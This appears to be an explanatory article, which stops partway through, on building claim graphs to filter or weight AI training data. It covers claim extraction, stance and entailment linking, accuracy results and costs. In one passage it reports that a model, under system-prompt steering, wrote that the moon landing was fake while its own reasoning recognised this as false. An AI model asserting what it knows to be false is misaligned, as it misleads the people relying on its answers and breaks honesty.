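# Automated claim graphs for curating AI training data

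## What a claim graph is and why one would be used on training data

A claim graph is a network that represents what a body of text asserts. Each node is a claim, meaning a statement that a reader can accept or reject without the surrounding text, though in some versions the nodes are the documents that make the claims. Links show where one claim supports or contradicts another. A program can use the links, outside evidence and facts about the sources to score each claim, usually by estimating how likely it is to be true.

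Several people have proposed using such a graph to curate the training data of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A curator, the person or organisation that chooses the sources, rules and thresholds, would remove texts whose claims score badly (filtering) or make them count for less in training (weighting). Researchers have built and measured most of the parts separately, but the complete system is still mostly a proposal, with a few small trials.

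### How a model learns a falsehood

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, this was more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Fine-tuning comes later and uses smaller, chosen data, such as model answers to questions. The pretraining objective does not account for whether the text is true, and Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues point out in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) that the human-written text used for pretraining varies in factuality and quality.

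For example, four texts might mention the same bridge. An archive record, T, correctly gives its opening year as 1932. Web page A gives 1931, and so does web page B, whose owner copied the date from A. The fourth text is an opinion column whose writer says that the city should never have built the bridge.

Now suppose that T, A and B are the only texts that give the date, and that the model has to fill in the year after "The bridge opened in". Let it give 1931 the probability p and 1932 the probability 1 − p. For each text, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the year in that text, so the average penalty is

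L(p) = −(2/3) ln p − (1/3) ln(1 − p).

This is smallest at p = 2/3, where it comes to about 0.64. A model that put two-thirds on the correct year instead would pay about 0.87, and training would push it back towards the wrong one. What the model has learned is prevalence, how often the texts make a claim. Page B carries no new evidence, yet it moves the best value of p from one half to two-thirds. (A real model has more than one phrase to go on. It may learn to give 1932 in text that reads like an archive record and 1931 in text that reads like a web page, but that is still prevalence, counted within each kind of text.)

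*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls errors of this sort imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have a high likelihood on the training distribution. It distinguishes them from plain incompetence, such as when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. A larger model that fits its training text better should make fewer mistakes like that and more imitative ones, because it reproduces popular errors more reliably.

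TruthfulQA tests this idea with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects from health and law to superstition. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless answer about glass, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family.

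Some of that gap is by design. Lin and colleagues threw out draft questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437, and then drew on that experience to write 380 more. But larger models did better than smaller ones on questions with the same syntax that didn't involve a misconception. This suggests that the models' false answers come from imitating misconceptions rather than from odd phrasing in the questions.

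### What has happened to TruthfulQA since

The finding that bigger models repeat more myths has not lasted, so it is no longer an argument for a claim graph. In January 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, from the benchmark's makers, reported that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level, and that the most capable models now often got the highest scores. The paper attributed part of the change to training after the pretraining stage, but models without any such training also seemed to improve with size. Next-token prediction still rewards prevalence, so any correction has to come from somewhere else, whether from the choice of data, from later training or from the model's own ability to tell kinds of text apart.

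The test's multiple-choice version also had a flaw. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. The test's creators released a replacement with one true and one false answer per question, although their own comparison of the two versions suggested that models had not exploited the flaw much.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) then audited the replacement in *Judging by the Cover*. They computed six surface features of each answer, related to negation, hedging and length. A plain logistic regression on those features told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Negation contributed most. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, according to the project page of the same name. Namjoo and colleagues cut the set from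 790 pairs to 476, on which the same method does barely better than chance. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also notes evidence that TruthfulQA has leaked into training data.

A gain on the uncleaned benchmark would be weak evidence that a claim graph makes models more truthful, since a training set full of sentences that begin with "No" might produce some of that gain.

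### The stages of the system

The links in a claim graph record whether claims agree or contradict each other. Other graphs used to select training data may not record this. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), for example, describes a method that picks pretraining documents by their position in a graph of the web, and models of 412 million and 1.4 billion parameters trained on such a selection. The links in that graph join websites, so a link from page B to page A suggests that B's owner knew of A, but doesn't show whether the two pages agree. Building a graph that records agreement and contradiction takes several steps.

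1. Extract the claims. A program, nowadays often a language model, breaks each text into atomic claims, which carry one piece of information each and make sense without their original context. "It opened in 1931" has to become a sentence that names the bridge. The extraction prompt in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks for claims that are verifiable, indivisible and self-contained, and asks for them whether or not they are true.

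2. Link them. The program decides which claims bear on each other and how. A and B make the same claim, and it contradicts T's, because a bridge opens for the first time only once. If one text, when true, makes another true, the relation is entailment. Whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a claim is its stance.

3. Check them. The program looks for evidence outside the collection, say a newspaper from the week of the opening, and returns a verdict of supports, refutes or not enough information.

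4. Score them. An algorithm combines the links, the verdicts and what it has on the sources. A bare count of texts favours 1931 by two to one; an algorithm that detects the copying, or that starts from a seed set (claims or sources that the curator declares trustworthy in advance) with T in it, can come out differently.

5. Turn the scores into training data. The curator might drop A and B, keep them at a lower weight, correct the date in them, or write new questions and answers from the claims that scored well.

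The score is supposed to track truth, but the algorithm can observe only stand-ins for it, such as prevalence, source authority and coherence. Source authority is the standing of whoever makes a claim, as distinct from the evidence given for it. Coherence is how well a set of claims fits together, and false claims can be coherent. If another web page mentions the bridge's tenth anniversary in 1941, it fits with A and B, but all three are wrong. Much of the difficulty lies in telling these stand-ins apart from truth when nobody has the archive to hand.

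Mistakes also enter before any scoring starts. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a small working pipeline that splits text into sentences, extracts claims from them, checks the claims and fine-tunes a model on the results. The splitter can cut at the wrong punctuation mark, the extraction step can invent or miss claims, and rewriting a claim so that it stands alone can add information that no source supports. The checking model, MiniCheck, reached 83.1% accuracy on human-labelled biographical claims, about one percentage point below GPT-4o. Because the pipeline treats Wikipedia pages as its ground truth, it also counts a correct claim as unsupported if Wikipedia lacks the information, such as a date that appears only in an archive.

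### What alignment training data covers

Alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as people intend. Developers have typically done most of it after pretraining, but that is changing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists alignment improvements that begin with the composition of the pretraining data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes later training towards the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. "Alignment training data" therefore covers factual text, advice, and examples of values or conduct used at any stage of training.

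A claim graph suits factual text better than it suits advice or examples of conduct. Advice mixes facts with judgement. The advice to close a bridge to lorries, for example, depends on how much weight the girders can bear, which an engineer can measure, and on how much risk the town will accept, which is a matter of judgement. An example of conduct, such as a dialogue in which an assistant admits that it does not know a date, may contain almost no claims about the world that a checker could test.

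The opinion column is the clearest example of the problem because its claim, that the city should never have built the bridge, is a judgement. The extraction prompt in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* excludes judgements, so a curator who follows it gets no score for the column. If the curator scores it anyway, the score measures how far the column agrees with other opinions, or with the curator's own.

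Correct knowledge also doesn't guarantee truthful conduct. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on factual questions without web access, its net score was higher than that of every other Claude model except Mythos 5. But it did worse than recent models in a test of honesty under pressure. When a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) steered it that way, it would write that the moon landing was fake, even though its written reasoning identified the claim as false. Examples of truthful conduct might have helped with this, but better-checked claims about the moon landing would not have.

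### Who has proposed the whole system

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, already listed filtering training data for truth as one way to make models more truthful. They also warned that political interests could capture the mechanism that judges truth and use it for censorship or propaganda, or that the mechanism could accidentally entrench the beliefs of its time.

Peterson's *Truth-seeker* (2024), a short conference abstract, is the earliest of three proposals that come close to a complete system. It describes agents (language models that carry out a task in several steps) that break documents into statements, query search engines about them, and score each statement by how well sourced it is, how consistent it is with the rest of the knowledge base, and whether it is fact, opinion or bias. The scores are used to filter training data or to enrich it, for instance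 by adding sources. The proposal covers nearly every stage, but the abstract contains no results.

*Improving Truth-Seeking in LLMs*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong by a physician and drug developer, is less developed. It would give a model an internal store of verified claims. Basic physical laws would have near-constitutional status, and rival theories would each keep their own score until better evidence distinguishes between them. The model would mainly use the store to look things up when answering, and the design doesn't involve any training. Its author calls the details speculative, and the forum's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models.

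The proposal relies on public scrutiny through Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-generated alternative to Wikipedia. But CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that the chatbot Grok does the editing there and that by February 2026 it was also the main source of suggested edits. Relying on Grokipedia to check a store of claims would therefore largely mean using one model to confirm another.

Emin Temiz, who fine-tunes open models and runs his own model leaderboard, announced the most literal version of this idea in 2026. His "truth db" would compare all claims with one another, let them strengthen or weaken each other, and use the resulting scores to choose fine-tuning data, which he has so far done largely by hand. He has started work on it, but the announcement includes no algorithm or measurements.

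Among large developers, Musk has come closest to promising something similar. In June 2025 he said that his company's model Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). He asked users of his social network, X, to send in "divisive facts" for this (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*). Fourteen months later, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, mentions synthetic data from earlier Grok models and filtering for quality and safety, but describes no system for checking claims.

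The other developers' documents are similar. OpenAI's summary of 2 September 2026 lists quality filtering, safety filtering and deduplication (removing repeated text). Anthropic's system card, dated a day earlier, mentions deduplication and classification, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, adds only measures against illegal content. As of early September 2026, none of these three companies had documented a claim graph in its account of training these models. This finding does not extend to Google, and it is weak evidence about what the three companies do in private, since the public summaries are short forms that deal mostly with where data came from. Deduplication would at least catch page B if its owner had copied page A word for word, but probably not if the owner had rephrased it.

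The nearest published research from a large developer is by Tan and colleagues at Meta. They used an already trained model to rewrite passages of pretraining text and to judge possible continuations for quality, safety and factuality, then rewarded the new model for the winning continuations. With a model of 1.4 billion parameters, factuality improved by 36.2% relative to ordinary pretraining. However, their method doesn't use a graph to link claims across documents, and the factuality judge is instructed to assume that the human-written continuation is accurate. If that continuation came from web page A, a new model that wrote 1932 would get a lower score.

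## Extracting claims and arguments from text

Two lines of research are relevant to extraction, the first stage of building a claim graph. Argument mining identifies conclusions, the premises that support them and the relations between them. Claim extraction, which comes mostly from fact-checking, identifies checkable statements. A claim graph needs both because it has to record what a text asserts and which assertions the writer offers as reasons for others.

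Suppose that web page A, dated March 2026, contains this paragraph:

> The bridge opened in 1931. The council's engineer told reporters that its girders may fail within ten years if nobody treats the rust. The council should therefore close it to lorries, although the detour would add an hour to every delivery. Tickets for the anniversary fair go on sale on Friday.

### Argument mining step by step

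An argument mining program first separates argumentative passages from the rest of the text. It then cuts those passages into units, labels each unit as a conclusion or a premise, and links the units that support or attack each other. It uses words such as "therefore" and "although" as clues. The last column shows what an extractor built for fact-checking would keep.

| Unit | Label in argument mining | Link | Checkable claim? |
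|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 | none | none | yes |
| its girders may fail within ten years if nobody treats the rust | premise | supports closing the bridge to lorries | only that the engineer said it |
| The council should close it to lorries | conclusion | | no |
| the detour would add an hour to every delivery | premise | attacks closing the bridge to lorries | yes |
| Tickets for the anniversary fair go on sale on Friday | none | none | yes |

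Argument mining discards the opening year, the one claim that contradicts the archive record, and the fact-checking extractor discards the recommendation, which is the point of the paragraph. Many papers on argument mining also use "claim" only for the conclusion, whereas in a claim graph the premises are claims as well.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) puts 33 existing datasets into one format and tests eleven language models on 46 tasks. It scores most tasks by macro F1, which averages the F1 score over the labels. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model finds), and a perfect score is 1. The best model, GPT-4.1 with four worked examples in the prompt, averaged 0.60 on the argument mining tasks.

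Models did much worse at extracting the units from the text. On a dataset of web discourse, GPT-4.1 scored 0.21 and the best fine-tuned model scored 0.27. The scoring is strict, since a unit counts only if it matches the human annotator's exactly, and an extra "that" before "its girders" would make it wrong. *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (2026) points out that where a unit begins and ends is partly a matter of interpretation. It also reports that models occasionally alter the text they have been told to copy.

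GPT-4.1 is also an old model, so current ones may well do better. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tests models up to GPT-5.2 and finds that the GPT models outperform Llama and DeepSeek.

### Unfamiliar subjects

A curator's collection will cover subjects that no argument mining dataset covers, so a model trained on those datasets has to work on unfamiliar subjects. The most direct evidence on whether models can do this comes from BERT-type models, smaller language models that label text and were the standard tool before today's chatbots. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) trained four of them to tell argumentative sentences from others. They used 17 datasets, training each model on one at a time and testing it on all of them. The best model averaged 0.79 on the dataset it had trained on, where guessing would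 give about 0.5. On the other datasets, 97% of the results were lower than 0.79 and 62% were lower than 0.65.

They then deleted the punctuation and words such as "because" and "therefore", about half of each sentence. Three of the four models did almost as well on unfamiliar datasets as they had with the full sentences, which suggests that they had mostly learned which topics people argue about. The datasets also define arguments differently, which explains some of the drop in performance on unfamiliar ones. One dataset counts a sentence as an argument if it contains a marker such as "so", "if" or "but".

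Ajjour and colleagues tested larger models on new tasks instead of new subjects. The best score for extracting units fell from 0.27 to 0.21 when the models had trained only on the other tasks. This drop is smaller, but the starting score was already very low.

### Making claims stand alone

Claimify, a claim extraction method from Microsoft, is an example of the fact-checking approach. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe how it uses a language model in three steps. The model first drops sentences with nothing verifiable and trims the unverifiable parts from others. It then checks for ambiguity and drops the whole sentence if readers would probably not agree on its meaning. Finally, it splits what remains into self-contained claims and puts anything it inferred from context in square brackets.

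Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose information. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." Split in two, it becomes a claim that the database crashed at 09:18 and a claim that the website went offline. The second claim no longer has a time, and the causal link between the crash and the outage is lost.

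Splitting a sentence into claims also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York could eventually yield the claim that California exists. If a text's score is the average over its claims, splitting the text finely enough will raise the score by adding trivially true claims.

Pronouns are usually easier to resolve than relative dates. "He received the Nobel Prize" becomes "Albert Einstein received the Nobel Prize", but resolving "within ten years" requires knowing when the text was first written. In a paragraph published on page A in March 2026, the phrase means by March 2036. If page B's owner copies the paragraph two years later, an extractor that relies on page B's date will resolve the same phrase to 2038.

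A claim can also look complete when it lacks context. In another example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker might find that he opposes AI regulation and mark the claim false. To test for this problem, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version of each claim with all the missing context, search for evidence on both versions, and compare the verdicts. With Google Search, 11.5% of Claimify's claims got a different verdict when the context was added. For another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the original claim did not support the version with context.

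Merging paraphrases is the last operation. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (Chausson and Ross, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to extract 15,871 claims from tweets about the 2020 US election, then reduced them to a catalogue of 594. Software sorted the claims into 9,332 groups with similar meanings. The researchers set aside groups with fewer than five tweets, then sorted, merged and relabelled the remaining 1,022 by hand.

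So the largest cut came from dropping rare claims. That makes sense in a study of what political communities keep saying. In a graph that is supposed to track truth, it would let prevalence in before any scoring had started, and the archive record's 1932, which only one text gives, would be gone. Some of the merged labels also cover two claims at once, such as "The media is biased or corrupt", where evidence of bias would not show corruption. And software that groups sentences by similarity could easily put "The bridge opened in 1931" together with "The bridge opened in 1932". The contradiction would then disappear from the graph. (Judging whether two claims really agree is a separate task.)

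### How a warning becomes a false claim

The engineer's sentence on page A has a speaker, a hedge and a condition, and an extractor can lose them one at a time:

1. The council's engineer said that the bridge's girders may fail by March 2036 if nobody treats the rust.
2. The bridge's girders may fail by March 2036 if nobody treats the rust.
3. The bridge's girders may fail by March 2036.
4. The bridge's girders will fail by March 2036.

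If the council treats the rust and the girders hold, the fourth claim is false, but the first can still be true. The graph would then mark page A down for a claim it doesn't contain. If the curator uses the claims to write new training text before 2036, the model might learn to treat as certain something that nobody said was certain.

Language models often change how certain a claim sounds when they reword it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across their scientific and medical tasks, most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The problem persisted in larger models. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings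 it rewrote as news. Instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty reduced the average share of paraphrases with changed certainty from 51% to 40%.

These figures are rough, because another model did the judging and the study's human annotators often disagreed with one another. Paraphrasing also differs from extraction, though an extractor has to rephrase a claim to make it self-contained, and a pipeline may do so several times. In radiology reports, the share of sentences to which Claude Haiku 4.5 had added certainty rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five.

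One remedy is to store the speaker and the certainty in labelled fields next to the claim. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had two models shorten notes on 60 claims under tight word limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the claim's standing 30% of the time when it was in labelled fields and 14% when it was in brackets within the sentence. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 56% and 41%. The fields helped least when a claim's sources disagreed, but only seven claims were of that kind. This could be a problem for a claim graph, where one node may represent many texts. Kwon's format also has no field for conditions, so a condition such as "if nobody treats the rust" would have to stay in the claim itself.

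Keeping the speaker in an extracted claim can leave what the speaker said unchecked. *TriQua* (2026), a method for evaluating factuality, prompts the model to treat a reported opinion as a fact about who holds it. A checker can then confirm that the engineer gave the warning without establishing anything about the girders. Likewise, "Web page A gives 1931 as the opening year" is true whether or not that year is correct. A page of accurately attributed falsehoods could score highly in a graph that stores only such reports, so the graph needs one node for the report and another for its content.

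### How accurate claim extraction is

The best results come from tidy text. Metropolitansky and Larson ran Claimify with GPT-4o on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. A model labeled 99% of the extracted claims as following from the source. Its labels differed from the researchers' own in 5 of 80 cases. Claimify also reached an F1 of 93.5% at identifying which sentences contained a factual claim.

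Extracting claims from tweets is harder. Chausson and Ross found that 88% of Claude Sonnet 5's claims about the election were in the tweets it attached them to, as were 87% in a second set about the 2022 football World Cup. But the model found only 56% and 63% of the claims that a human annotator had found, counting partial matches, and 29% and 23% counting only exact matches. Most of the wrong claims were extrapolations, such as "FIFA is corrupt" from a tweet that blamed FIFA for enabling a situation. The model also took some sarcasm literally and attributed some quotations to the person quoting them.

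*Peerify* (2026), which extracts claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, shows the same trade-off. One extractor, Fenice, had a precision of 0.87 but found only 54% of the reference claims. Another, Gemma, found 76% but produced more than three times as many claims. Three extractors scored between 0.33 and 0.52 out of 1 on a test of whether claims made sense out of context.

All such figures depend on a reference list of the claims that should be extracted. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), no dataset lists every atomic claim in its texts, so a valid claim may count as an error because the annotators divided the text into broader claims. That would make precision look too low. Low recall matters more for curation, because a claim that the extractor misses is never scored, so a text containing a false claim can pass the filter.

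### What does not become a checkable claim

Even a perfect extractor would leave much of a training set unscored. No fact check can settle the opinion column's judgement, or statements such as "This World Cup is great", which Chausson and Ross deliberately extract. A prediction about the girders is either true or false, but nobody will know which until 2036, and until then a checker can only test the reasons for it. An instruction such as "keep your answers short" is neither true nor false.

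Fiction and satire cause a different problem because their sentences look just like claims. A novel in which the bridge collapses in 1950 yields an atomic, self-contained and false statement, so a curator who filters out false claims would remove the novel for describing invented events. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a program that treats everything as verifiable will also extract examples and hypotheticals. In examples of conduct, any claims may be incidental. If an assistant comforts a shopkeeper who lost customers when the bridge closed, the example teaches tone and judgement, and a cold, useless reply could state the same few facts correctly.

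How much a graph can represent therefore depends heavily on the data. *VERISCORE* (2024) reports 0.92 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's responses to prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations, and 0.03 in its creative stories. In the Copilot answers, 63% of sentences contained a factual claim.

Alignment data can contain many factual claims and still be meant to teach other things too. PRISM is a dataset of people's conversations with language models and their survey answers about how they want such models to behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked the factual claims in a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. There were so many claims that they spent at most 30 minutes on each conversation. In the survey, 49% of the 1,500 respondents asked for truthfulness, more than for any other quality, so the part of the data that a claim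 graph can represent matters to people. But respondents also asked for friendliness, politeness and caution, which a truth score doesn't measure.

A curator would need a separate rule for everything without a score. Treating "no score" as a low score would remove most creative stories, for instance, however good they were.

### Argument quality in place of truth

For text that contains reasoning but few checkable facts, a curator might score the argument instead, but a well-reasoned argument can start from a false premise. One example is "Every bridge that opened before 1935 is unsafe for lorries; this bridge opened before 1935; so it is unsafe for lorries." The conclusion follows, but the first premise is false because some old bridges are strong enough. Formal rules that determine which arguments survive attack would catch the false premise only if another text in the collection attacked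 it.

Models are also poor at judging argument quality, which was the hardest skill for most of the models that Ajjour and colleagues tested. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. In these tasks, a model must decide, for example, which of two arguments is better or whether a claim needs revision, without outside evidence on the premises. Some specific faults are easier to find. A fine-tuned Mistral model with 22 billion parameters scored 0.91 at spotting personal attacks, but a writer who makes a personal attack may still be right about the disputed claim.

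Argument quality could still be useful for choosing examples that teach a model how to reason, because there the curator wants the model to learn the form of the argument. But using it as a stand-in for truth favours skilled writers over plain records. The archive record gives its date without any argument, so a curator who ranked the texts about the bridge by argument quality would probably put the opinion column above it.

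## Deciding whether texts support or oppose a claim

After extraction, a program has a list of claims but no links between them. Stance detection and entailment models can both supply these links. Stance detection identifies whether a text supports or opposes a target, which can be a claim, a person or a policy. Entailment models identify whether one text entails or contradicts another.

Stance detection can be recast as an entailment task. *Improving Stance Detection by Leveraging Measurement Knowledge from Social Sciences* (2022) rewrites the target as a sentence, such as "I am in favour of traditional gender role division", and checks whether the text entails it. The conversion is imperfect, partly because entailment datasets differ a lot from stance datasets. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that an off-the-shelf entailment model did poorly at labelling the political stance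 of chatbot answers, and uses a fine-tuned classifier instead.

### Stance, entailment and truth

Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines stance as how someone would answer a proposition. Stance is distinct from tone, as in his example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful but opposes Trump.

In the bridge example, the two methods would draw different links:

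| Text | Target claim | Entailment | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page B: the bridge opened in 1931 | The bridge opened in 1931 | supports | for, or neutral |
| Archive record T: the bridge opened in 1932 | The bridge opened in 1931 | contradicts | against, or neutral |
| Web page A: the detour would add an hour to every delivery | The council should close the bridge to lorries | no link | against |
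| Opinion column: the city should never have built the bridge | The city was right to build the bridge | contradicts | against |
| A new page: many websites give 1931 as the opening year | The bridge opened in 1931 | no link | neutral |

The "or neutral" entries follow a rule that *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives its models: a text is neutral if it "merely reports information". An archive record only reports information, so a stance classifier that follows this rule could leave T without a link to 1931, even though T and page A can't both be right.

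Entailment, by contrast, misses opposition that involves no contradiction. The sentence about the detour opposes closing the bridge but contradicts no fact, since the council could close the bridge and the detour would still take an hour. A graph with only entailment links would leave out this objection. When an entailment model does find a contradiction between two judgements, as with the opinion column, this doesn't show that either is false.

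Neither kind of link shows that a claim is true. Page B supports page A only because page B's owner copied the date. Burnham's definition of entailment is also looser than logical entailment, because it depends on what a human reader would infer is most likely true. Someone who reads the engineer's warning might infer that the girders will fail, and a link based on that inference would lose the uncertainty that careful extraction had preserved.

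### Choosing which pairs to compare

Comparing every claim with every other quickly takes too much computation, so a program usually starts with a fast search. The program converts each claim into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks the pairs by similarity and sends only the closest to a language model to classify.

Qian, Li and Wang (2025), in *ClaimTrust*, did this with 814 political news articles, as the first stage of a system that scores documents by their agreement with one another. They extracted 2,173 claims, which make

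2,173 × 2,172 / 2 = 2,359,878 pairs.

The language model compared only the 4,036 most similar pairs, or 0.17% of the total. It classified 965 of these as supporting or contradicting each other and the other 3,071 as unrelated.

Qian and colleagues say that this cutoff captured 99% of the meaningful relations, but they don't explain how they tested this. If they are right, the 2.36 million skipped pairs contain only about ten more relations. That would be hard to confirm, since even a random sample of 10,000 skipped pairs would probably include none of the ten. If one in a thousand skipped pairs held a relation, the search would have missed about 2,400, more than twice as many as it found.

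The search also prevents false links. If the classifier wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, it would produce about 31 false links among the 3,071 unrelated pairs it checked. If it had checked all 2.36 million pairs, it would have produced about 23,600, far outnumbering the real links.

The last step is to attach a confidence to each link. ClaimTrust records only 1 for support, −1 for contradiction and 0 for neither. A finer method would use the classifier's probabilities. If these are 5% for support, 85% for contradiction and 10% for no relation between T and page A, the link could get the weight 0.05 − 0.85 = −0.80. Another option is to ask the same model several times. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which one team asked its model ten times about each tweet and looked again at any tweet on which fewer than eight answers agreed. But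 a model can give the same wrong answer ten times, so the curator would still have to check the confidences against hand-labelled pairs.

### What this would cost for a pretraining corpus

GPT-6 Astra was pretrained on more than 10 trillion tokens. If each document has about 1,000 tokens and yields 2.7 claims, as in ClaimTrust, the corpus would contain 10 billion documents and 27 billion claims, or roughly 3.6 × 10²⁰ pairs of claims.

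Li and colleagues paid $3.90 to run a similar task on 3,006 short English texts with GPT-5.6, and $0.07 with Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI designed for choosing from fixed options. Even at Jev's price, comparing all the pairs would cost about nine quadrillion dollars. At ClaimTrust's rate of 1.9 comparisons per claim, the roughly 50 billion comparisons would cost $1.2 million with Jev or $64 million with GPT-5.6, which a large developer could afford.

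But this estimate is probably too low. Fewer than three claims per news article is very few, and ten times as many claims would make a hundred times as many pairs. Each claim also has more relevant partners in a larger collection. If 1,000 web pages copy the date 1931, they form 499,500 pairs that agree and only 1,000 pairs in which a copy conflicts with T. A program that keeps the most similar pairs will fill its list with the copies first, so it may leave out the conflicting pairs before any scoring begins. Merging the copies beforehand would help, as long as the software doesn't merge 1931 with 1932.

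A similarity search also misses contradictions between claims that have little wording in common. "In the summer of 1932 the ferry was still the only way across the river" contradicts the claim that the bridge opened in 1931, but it doesn't mention the bridge. Even if the search finds such a pair, the stance may be hard to determine. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) notes that determining stance automatically is harder when two texts overlap less. Albalawi and colleagues found the same problem in tweets that opposed electric cars by complaining about the power grid.

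Some contradictions appear only when three or more claims are considered together. Suppose one page gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, another gives the same year for a nearby tunnel, and a third puts the bridge's opening a year after the tunnel's. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't, so a classifier that compares only two claims at a time will miss the contradiction.

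Comparing each document with a short list of questions chosen in advance takes less computation, because the work grows in proportion to the number of documents instead of its square. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They still sampled at most 500,000 documents from each pretraining dataset because they lacked the computing power to process everything. This approach works for disputes the curator already knows about, but it would never find the disagreement over the bridge's date.

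### How accurate the labels are

The competition tested whether systems worked on subjects they hadn't been trained on. Teams trained their systems on Arabic tweets about subjects such as covid vaccines and digital transformation. The best F1 score was 0.90 on tweets about women driving, which is related to one of the training subjects, and 0.94 on tweets about electric cars and a three-term school year, which are unrelated to any of them.

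These scores average only the "for" and "against" labels. With the neutral label included, the two systems scored 0.66 and 0.88. The most common error was to assign a stance to a neutral text, such as a news headline or a factual report about a regulation. This is a serious weakness for a claim graph, because a page that only reports a claim would count as endorsing it.

Seven in ten of the tweets about the school year opposed it, while those about women driving were evenly split and often sarcastic, so the higher score on unrelated subjects doesn't mean that transfer gets easier as subjects become less related. Some of the leading teams also used information that a curator wouldn't have. One inferred its pattern of errors from the leaderboard, and another fitted its answers to the number of tweets the organisers had announced for each label.

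Li and colleagues tested models without training them on the task and with their reasoning modes turned off. On the English texts, GPT-5.6 was right 78.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 74.8%. On 2,584 Chinese conversations about new subjects, they were right 74.7% and 72.5% of the time, while a cheaper model, Qwen3.8-Flash, was right 54.6% of the time. Every model did worse when the target was a whole claim instead of a noun phrase. GPT-5.6's F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.71. This is a problem for claim graphs, where every target is a claim.

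GPT-5.6 made 655 errors on the Chinese conversations. Only 35 confused "for" with "against", and the other 620 involved the neutral label. A graph made with such a model would have few links with the wrong sign, but many missing or unwarranted ones.

Entailment judgements are no more reliable in the older results of *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Five large models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged whether a document supported a claim. Their balanced accuracy was between 70% and 74% across seven datasets, where guessing gives 50%. The only labels were "support" and "unsupport", so a document that contradicted a claim got the same label as one that didn't address it. In a claim graph, documents that don't address a claim would then be counted as opposing it.

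People disagree about these labels as well. Ceron and colleagues had two annotators label 200 documents from a pretraining dataset. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was 0.48 on financial policy. Burnham found that human coders disagreed on 34% of texts about Trump that didn't name him, compared with 20% of those that did. A text that leaves out necessary context may not have a clear correct label.

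### Political and cultural bias

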